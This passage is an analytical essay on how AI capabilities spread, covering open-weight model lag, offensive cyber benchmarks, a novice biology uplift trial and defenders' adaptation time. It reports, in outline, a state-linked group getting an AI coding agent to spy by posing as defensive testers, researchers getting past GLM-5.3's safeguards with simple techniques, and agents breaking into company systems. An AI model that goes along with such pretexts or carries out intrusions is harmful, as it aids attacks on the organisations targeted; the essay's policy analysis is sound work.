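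Source code, the text that programmers write, is very nearly the finished program, because any computer with standard tools can turn it into working software. A drawing of a jet engine is much further from a working engine. Once Zimmermann had published his code, users had the principles, the product and the means of making more copies, without needing a factory or an apprenticeship. Designing a secure new encryption method still took rare skill, but users didn't need to design one because a good one was free.

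The controls also ended for political reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the removal of the controls to court rulings and executive decisions. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. A government willing to accept the legal and commercial consequences could have kept the controls longer, but it could not have recovered the copies already abroad.

### Four kinds of access to AI

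How far AI has spread depends on which kind of access one counts. A person may know the published methods, use a model through a company's service, hold a copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters), or be able to train a leading model.

The published methods for building AI systems have spread almost everywhere. Kapoor and Narayanan call the core techniques well known, and anyone with an internet connection can read the papers that introduced them. But reading those papers does not give a person an AI system, just as learning Newton's third law does not give a person an engine.

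A service such as ChatGPT lets people use a model that stays on the company's computers. The company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, though this does not always prevent harm. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The group had told the model that the work was defensive security testing. Anthropic noticed the spying because it ran through the company's own service.

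A government can also end this kind of access suddenly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Companies and government departments in allied countries lost access to them without warning, much as Comac lost its engines a year earlier.

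Downloaded weights are closer to published code, because anyone who has a copy can run it without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot recall it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, with weights for anyone to download. The British and American government institutes that test AI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. If a company runs the model as a service, it could add a further check or block the user, but nobody can do either for a downloaded copy.

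Kimi K3 is much harder to run than encryption software such as PGP, which ran on an ordinary home computer. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any laptop. Far more people can download it than can run it on their own machines, although those with money can rent suitable computers. Having the weights also does not enable someone to build the next model. People can adapt a downloaded model by training it further, but they do not receive the original data, the computing power or the experience of the engineers who trained it.

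The ability to train a leading model has spread least. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a small number of firms in the United States and China produce the most capable models, and that these two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run such systems. The cost of training a leading model has multiplied by two to three and a half each year. They conclude that most states can realistically aim to run models on their own computers and decide how their public services use them, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

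Kapoor and Narayanan seem to disagree, since they write that adversaries, especially states, can match the best capabilities within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. The two accounts differ mainly in which countries and companies they consider. A Chinese company with many thousands of specialised chips may well come close to an American one within months, while a country without such chips cannot begin. Chips are also physical goods, so governments can control them, as the United States does through its export rules. These rules limit who can train a model, but, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, they do much less to keep a dangerous capability out of general use if someone with the chips publishes the weights.

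Kapoor and Narayanan also ask people who want strict limits on AI whether they would restrict the movement of researchers who build the leading models. Britain's experience with its artisans suggests why this question arises. If training a model takes some tacit skill, a rival can acquire that skill by hiring the people who have it, and a government that wanted to prevent this would have to control where they work.

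### Can AI teach laboratory skill?

AI may also change how other skills spread. If a chatbot can coach a beginner through a difficult procedure, a lack of tacit knowledge will hold people back less than it did at Stepnogorsk. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that it can, arguing that AI gives people more written instructions but a beginner cannot tell which of them are wrong or how to adapt them to a particular laboratory.

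*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received safety training but no teaching in the techniques. A randomly chosen 76 participants could use only the ordinary internet, while the other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

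The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but this difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It met that standard among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

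Hong and colleagues then ran an analysis they had not planned before the trial, pooling all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent probability under the model that the true figure lies between 0.74, at which AI would reduce success, and 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and a higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

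The results partly support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and although the AI group first requested supplies sooner, it requested the correct ones at about the same rate as the group without AI. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show hands at work. But more than half of those without AI also learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Videos, web pages and repeated practice evidently gave beginners some of the skill that experts regard as tacit.

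The trial's greatest weakness is that so few participants completed the central tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to do so. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore compatible both with no effect and with one large enough to matter. The tasks were simpler than real projects in some respects, and participants did not have to find their own equipment or join the steps into one process. Newer models may do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. One of the trial's two named funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI companies. The Forum advised on the design, but neither funder had authority over it.

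The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from AI because they can recognise bad answers and ask better questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley likewise thinks experts can better interpret AI's answers, though they would still have to test them in the laboratory. If they are right, AI may help trained biologists learn unfamiliar techniques well before it can help beginners become biologists.

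## The best capability of the day and a fixed dangerous capability

The claim that AI capability spreads can be true of a fixed capability, meaning one set level of skill, but false of frontier capability, meaning the best that any system can do at the moment. Running a mile in under four minutes is like a fixed capability. Roger Bannister did it first in 1954, and well over a thousand runners have done it since. The world record is like frontier capability. It has not spread, because only the fastest runner holds it and it changes whenever somebody beats it.

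Something similar happened in AI in April 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). It scored 151.6 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, slightly more than the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2 and which customers could use only through a service. These scores come from the data behind Edwards and Emberson (2026), *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The margins of error are wide, so Kimi K2.6 may not have been better than GPT-5, but it was close. Within nine months of GPT-5's release, anyone who could run a very large model could use one roughly as capable as GPT-5, but by then the best closed model was well ahead.

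### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, applies the distinction to policy by separating frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target wants to watch or limit the most advanced systems, for example to learn how fast companies are approaching human-level AI. It can concentrate on a few very large, expensive computing clusters.

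A government with a fixed-capability target wants to keep a particular ability from people who would misuse it. Toner's examples are the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The first company to develop such an ability may spend a fortune, but the cost of reproducing it then falls quickly, so the government has to watch a growing number of people who need less and less equipment.

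Toner asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would come under scrutiny, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop this way. In AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less.

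### How efficiency helps leaders and followers at once

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had already explained why older levels of capability spread while the frontier advances. Developers get more out of each dollar they spend on compute, the computing power that trains a model, because chips improve and researchers find training methods that need less of it. They describe an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which every developer can reach a higher level on the same budget.

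They illustrate this with three developers, who have large, moderate and small budgets, and an ability called Capability X. At first nobody can afford it. As efficiency improves, the developer with the large budget reaches it first, then the one with the moderate budget. By the time the one with the small budget can afford it, the other two can already train something substantially better.

If one developer spends 100 times as much on training as another, and a new method triples the effective compute each dollar buys, both can train models that would previously have cost three times their budgets. The follower gains capabilities it lacked, but the leader still has 100 times as much effective compute. Leaders have also been raising their spending every year, so a follower with a fixed budget falls further behind in compute even as it acquires capabilities the leaders already had.

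This mechanism does not guarantee that the same company stays in front. A follower could find a better method and keep it secret, or the leader could waste its money. The leader's advantage also disappears on any task that several models can already do perfectly, because more compute cannot improve the result.

### What a $100 million capability costs three years later

How quickly a fixed capability becomes affordable depends on how fast the compute it requires falls, and estimates of that rate vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about 3 each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated a factor of about 6, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence,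 estimated about 16.

Suppose training a model to a given level of ability costs $100 million today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year and nothing else changes, the cost after *t* years is $100 million divided by *g* to the power *t*. With a 3-fold fall each year, the cost after three years is $100 million divided by 27, or about $3.7 million. A developer with only $1 million can afford to train such a model after log(100)/log(*g*) years.

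| Yearly fall in compute needed | Who estimates it | Cost after three years | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | $3.7 million | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI, December 2025 | $0.46 million | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, December 2025 | $24,000 | 1.7 |

If the cost falls at the slowest rate, a well-funded company can afford to reach the fixed capability level after three years, while at the fastest rate, reaching it by then costs about as much as a new car. The highest of the three costs is about 150 times the lowest, so anyone who relies on a single rate should have a good reason for choosing it.

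Even a single estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. Over three years, that interval alone gives a cost anywhere from about $0.7 million to $17 million. Their estimate also comes from tests of how well models released up to 2023 predict text, and progress on those tests may not match progress in the skills that worry governments.

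The example leaves out cheaper chips, which would reduce the cost further, and salaries, data and failed experiments, which would add to it. A developer who has never trained a model would probably fail more often. The calculation also assumes that efficiency gains continue at the same rate and hold for training runs as small as $24,000, which is uncertain. A follower benefits from a better training method only if it learns the method. If leading companies stop publishing, followers will have to rediscover their methods, hire people who know them, or train their own models on the answers of stronger ones.

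Most importantly, the example covers only people who train a model themselves. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model with the capability, everyone else can get the model without paying for training, though they still need computers to run it. For most would-be users of a fixed capability, how soon someone publishes such a model therefore matters more than the training cost.

### The measured lag of open-weight models

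Edwards and Emberson measured this lag for Epoch AI in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the group found an average of three months.

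The test is generous to open models. Edwards and Emberson counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of repeated recalculations from resampled data. If they had required the open model to score higher, the lag would have been six months. They also found that the gap in ability on each day averaged 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11). That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months.

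*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), has newer figures, for 3 December 2026. Raschka used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and looked for the first publicly available closed model to match each open one. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best open model from an American company, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

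When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It grew to 93 only because 29 days passed without a better open model. The measured lag therefore depends partly on the day chosen, and it will look small on the day of a major open release. Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Open and closed models have both improved enormously since 2024.

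All these measurements may understate the lag. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily for public tests, and Edwards and Emberson cite evidence that open models do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds of test and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside companies that may run them badly. The leading companies also do not release all their models, so, as Raschka points out, they may have reached a given score privately well before the public date.

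### The lag on cyber tasks

A general index does not show how soon a particular dangerous skill spreads. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the lag for hacking by comparing two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The first test gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work for a technically minded beginner to work for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

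AISI also used simulated company networks that a model has to break into without help. One of them takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025.

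AISI gives less weight to the networks than to the short tasks because it has fewer of them and they had no active defenders. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

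An open model seems to have made much of that jump soon afterwards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete attacks on software without human help, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that a rival's model is less safe than its own. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, found a slightly longer lag, of six to seven months, using a combined index of hacking tests to compare GLM-5.3 with the best closed models (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

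Another estimate, from Lyptus Research, shows how a fixed capability can spread without open models getting any closer to the frontier. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus timed hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, then measured the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Since 2024 that length has doubled every 5.7 months, and open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months, or one doubling. When the best closed models manage three-hour tasks, the best open ones manage tasks of about an hour and a half. If both trends hold, 5.7 months later open models will manage three-hour tasks and closed ones six-hour tasks, so the difference between them will have grown from an hour and a half to three hours.

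The gap also depends on how hard the test is. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on tests by the evaluation company Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of its objectives in simulated networks, against 81 per cent for an OpenAI model that only approved customers can use. In the harder of two scenarios, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

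In December 2026 AISI reported on a simulated network with much stronger protection. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, but the difference between the models is still clear. The median cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so this fixed capability was already getting cheaper before anyone had reported an open model that had it.

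### Rivalry between states and misuse by attackers

Frontier capability matters most for rivalry between states. If two countries both become ten times better at something, neither has gained on the other, so each cares mainly about its relative lead. Toner thinks export controls on chips make sense for preserving such a lead. They may reduce the number of countries and companies that can build the clusters of perhaps hundreds of thousands of advanced chips needed for frontier models, though they cannot stop someone from putting eight graphics chips in a basement.

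Fixed capability matters most when the concern is misuse. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a model good enough for that network, even if better ones exist. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when Z.ai released it, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. An American official who worries about China's position may find this reassuring. The head of the hospital needs to know what an attacker could do to the hospital with GLM-5.2, and can't learn that from a comparison with closed models.

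The worries and the measures do not match exactly. For some purposes, such as monitoring its own citizens' messages, a state may need only a fixed capability, and a rival's lead will not stop it from using that capability. A small lead may also be worth little if a state cannot turn it into weapons or economic growth before its rival catches up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explicitly separates the two measures. In its June 2026 data, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. That is the gap at one level of ability, and the best closed model scored 60.

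Arguments about whether containment is futile often use evidence about a fixed capability to draw conclusions about the best capability of the day, or the reverse. Falling training costs and downloadable models are good evidence that a fixed capability will be hard to keep from attackers for long, but much weaker evidence that export controls cannot preserve a lead in frontier models. Similarly, a lasting American lead would not show that others will be unable to acquire a dangerous capability.

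### Can defenders with better models always win?

If defenders could always use the best models against attackers with older ones, the relative lead would matter for misuse too, and the spread of an old capability would be much less alarming. Toner has heard people argue, for example, that a newer model could defend networks against attacks by an older one, or help scientists design vaccines against viruses that an older one had helped to engineer. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of preparing for a capability's spread.

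Some evidence suggests that early access to a better model helps defenders. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper that compared 13 large American companies in this programme with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not take part. The 13 companies disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than would otherwise be expected. However, Anthropic chose the companies, and the gain was only about 40 per cent when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. Neither figure measures how many attacks the programme prevented.

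Finding a flaw in software doesn't protect users until they install the fix. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could exploit this delay. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before users receive the update, and a published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Even if a defender with a better model had found and fixed every one of those flaws first, users would still have been exposed until their browsers updated.

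The better model also has to reach the people who need defending. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a disagreement about this. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a host of open models, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke into them in 2026. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

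Delangue has a point that defenders can copy a good defence widely. The Hugging Face case also suggests that a defender does not always need the best model, since the company relied partly on an open one. But Hugging Face is a technology company with skilled engineers, so its case shows little about what a small hospital could do with the same model.

Public records of software flaws are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A rise in disclosures could mean that defenders are getting ahead, that attackers are finding more to exploit, or both. In October 2026 companies disclosed so many serious flaws that people began to speak of a "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the most likely explanation is that more people and money are going into repairing software, and he takes reports of strained emergency teams as a sign that the system is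 working.

The reply is weaker still in biology. A better model may help to design a vaccine sooner, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions while the virus spreads. Toner's own list of defences includes measures that need no advanced AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment and checking orders for synthetic DNA. Defenders with better models can therefore beat attackers with older ones where a defence exists and they can put it in place quickly, as with software that updates automatically, but an attacker with last year's model may still succeed where installing the defence takes years.

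## Eventual spread and spread before safeguards are ready

The claim that powerful technologies eventually spread gives no date, so nothing that has happened so far can count against it. Human cloning has not spread, and nine states have nuclear weapons after eighty years, but a believer can always answer that wider spread is still to come. Meanwhile, each technology that does spread counts as confirmation. A claim that most countries will have a technology within thirty years can be tested, because it would be false if most countries still lacked the technology after that time.

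The claim that a technology will eventually spread also doesn't establish whether its spread will be dangerous, because it doesn't specify whether safeguards will be ready first. For example, anyone can look up how to attack thousands of old software flaws, but this does little harm where people installed the fixes long ago. Publishing the same instructions before any fix existed might have caused a disaster.

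### Comparing the lag with the preparation time

A claim that officials could use would compare two lengths of time. Let *L* be the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and its arrival in the hands of a named group, such as criminal gangs. Let *P* be the preparation time, which runs from the day defenders start work to the day their safeguards are in place. If defenders start when the capability first appears, spread outruns the safeguards when

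*L* < *P*

and the shortfall is *P* − *L*. Suppose that criminals get a new hacking ability four months after the first AI system has it, and that hospitals need ten months to secure their networks against it. The hospitals are then exposed for six months.

Governments can shorten this period by delaying the spread or by starting the defensive work sooner. If controls delay the spread by a further *D* months, and forecasters see the capability coming *W* months before it appears, the shortfall becomes *P* − (*L* + *D* + *W*). The hospitals' shortfall would close with any combination of extra delay and warning that totals six months, such as two months of delay and four of warning. If the hospitals could do the work in four months, they would need neither extra delay nor warning.

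A control that delays the spread of an ability for six months and then fails is still useful if hospitals have their safeguards ready by then. The delay doesn't help if hospitals don't start preparing until it ends.

The time a technology takes to spread and the time safeguards take to be ready both vary from case to case. A web browser that updates itself may be safe within days, while a water company may have to replace equipment that it cannot easily switch off. A state's hackers will usually get a capability before a small gang does. To show that a technology will spread dangerously early, someone has to give both times for a particular attacker and a particular target.

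### How long countries took to adopt older technologies

Using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries, Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. *Technology Adoption* (McCune, 2008), which describes a draft of the paper that put the average at 47 years, lists transport, telecommunications, information technology, health care and steel production among the fields covered. Adoption times varied widely between technologies and between countries, and countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

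*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) extends the model to 25 technologies in 139 countries and finds a similar average lag, 42 years. The blogger gulzar05 (2018) quotes a study with the same average, in which the lag at the 90th percentile is ten times as long as at the 10th. In that study, non-Western countries used the technologies about half as intensively as Western ones, so a technology can reach a country decades before most people there have it.

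Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converged three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones. They also found that countries that lead in one technology tend to lead in others.

All of these are lags in use. Gaining the ability to make a technology can take far longer, as it has with China's airliner engine.

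If a dangerous capability took 45 years to reach anyone who would misuse it, almost any safeguard could be ready in time. But 45 years is an average over countries, and a defender needs to know when the first dangerous group will have the capability. With a tenfold range, that could be decades before the average. The 45 years also measures something different from the few months by which open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones, so comparing the two doesn't show that spread has become a hundred times faster. Comin and Hobijn measured how long whole countries took to start using a technology. The few months end when someone publishes a model that others can download, and some countries may take years to make much use of it.

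### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the time available the "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen society against it. In that time, she suggests, governments could warn the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure about the attacks to expect and help them rework their security. Companies could use the best models to build defences into widely used software before attackers have equally good models. Planners could work out how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack. For biology, she suggests research towards a universal flu vaccine and better monitoring for outbreaks. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

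Her two ways of lengthening the buffer correspond to *D* and *W*. She supports limited delays, including the existing practice of keeping frontier models private for months or years before anyone publishes an open equivalent. She also wants better forecasts of particular capabilities, and praises AI companies for running trials of how much their models help people make biological weapons. In her view, the buffer starts once a capability is clearly forecast, even if no model has it yet. She thought the buffer had already started for models able to help a novice make a known pathogen, and cited OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of this capability.

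The laboratory trial of 153 novices in the summer of 2025 then found no clear benefit from AI on its main measure. Toner may still have been right to start the clock early, since preparing too soon mostly costs money. But false alarms also do harm if officials who prepared for a threat that did not come pay less attention to the next warning.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already worked out a broader framework in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. They contrast this with interventions that change which capabilities exist or who can get them, such as filters on a model's answers. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for a hotter world. Like Toner, they expect controls on capabilities to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper.

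"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path from a capability to a harm into five stages: somebody develops the capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few people see the most sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a thief who gets in learns less (remedy).

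The framework matters to the comparison of times because each kind of safeguard has its own *P*. A power company may need years to replace insecure equipment but only a few weeks to write a plan for restoring supply. The plan won't keep an attacker out, but it shortens the blackout. Bernardi and colleagues present their examples as illustrations, not recommendations, and give no times for their measures, so anyone who uses the framework has to find the times elsewhere.

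Toner warns that the buffer may be too short. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no lag. Overhauling the security of critical infrastructure might also turn out to be extremely hard, which would lengthen the time needed to prepare. She is least optimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and conflict between states. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adapting along the way would work against AI systems that escape human control.

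### How long the head start from Project Glasswing lasted

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 was close to a deliberate trial of this idea. On 7 April the company announced that the model could find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic offered it to defenders through a programme, Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it generally. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* puts the number of participating organisations at about fifty, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic wrote in the announcement, quoted by Lambert, that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

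A competitor had a similar model within weeks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. However, OpenAI kept the weights private.

When open models catch up depends on which ability is compared. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at discovering software flaws. But in July, the British and American testing institutes compared how well models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model for hacking, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

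Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, planned to release it to the public about two weeks later, after strengthening its safeguards. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, the weights came out around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. By Z.ai's unverified figures, GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, at identifying flaws, but scored 54.4 per cent to Mythos 5's 78.0 at exploiting them. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, judged at the end of September that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". Epoch AI's longer estimate of the gap in hacking would put equal ability in October or November.

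Z.ai's two-week delay was a small example of the kind Toner favours, though the safeguards added in that time seem to have been weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview may also have lengthened the lag, by keeping the model's answers from competitors who might have trained on them. Researchers at Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 partly on the answers of GPT-5.5 and another Anthropic model, but they did not prove it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

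Defenders did have a warning. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, an AISI official, said on 4 June that open models might be only five to seven months behind. Counted from 7 April, that meant early September to early November, and GLM-5.3 came about a week before that period began.

### How much defenders repaired in time

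Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. By late May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and counted 23,019 possible flaws. According to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, it had reported 530 serious ones to the programmers who maintain the projects, and they had fixed 75. Fixing a serious flaw took them two weeks on average, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

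Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public register of findings on 8 September, shortly after GLM-5.3 became available. Anthropic's total had risen to 26,153. Maintainers had received about 2,300 reports, excluding those Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, and had repaired 202 of the flaws, or 9 per cent. Anthropic's summary page listed 421 repairs, which would still be less than a fifth of the reports.

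By 2 November the total was 37,966 findings, and the register listed 217 repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes this as under half a per cent of all findings, but it is about 0.6 per cent. Maintainers had repaired about 4 per cent of the flaws they had been told about. That share had halved since September because new reports were arriving far faster than repairs.

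These numbers make the programme look worse than it was. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Anthropic updates the register only occasionally, and the register seems to omit much of what the partners repaired in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than the register's total. Many findings were also wrong or minor. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious, while the maintainers called 51.3 per cent serious. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and concluded that 19 described no security flaw.

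False reports still take time to check. Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed by hand only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It began sending unverified reports in bulk to maintainers who asked for them, which moved the checking to people who often had less time for it.

### How long organisations take to install a fix

After a maintainer writes a fix, each organisation that uses the software has to install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* describes an analysis of February 2026 data by the credit-rating company Moody's. The median time to install a fix was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for the rest. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* reports medians from Microsoft that vary greatly with the kind of machine.

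From these figures we can estimate how early a maintainer had to learn of a flaw for the fix to be in place by 28 August. The table allows the maintainer two weeks to write the fix and adds the median time to install it.

| Where the fix has to go | Median time to install | Latest day to tell the maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Windows workstations | about 2 weeks | 31 July |
| Windows servers | over a month | mid-July |
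| Linux servers | over 10 weeks | 5 June |
| Organisations in the Moody's data, flaws not yet in use by attackers | 107 days | 29 April |
| The slowest network equipment | over a year | August 2025 |

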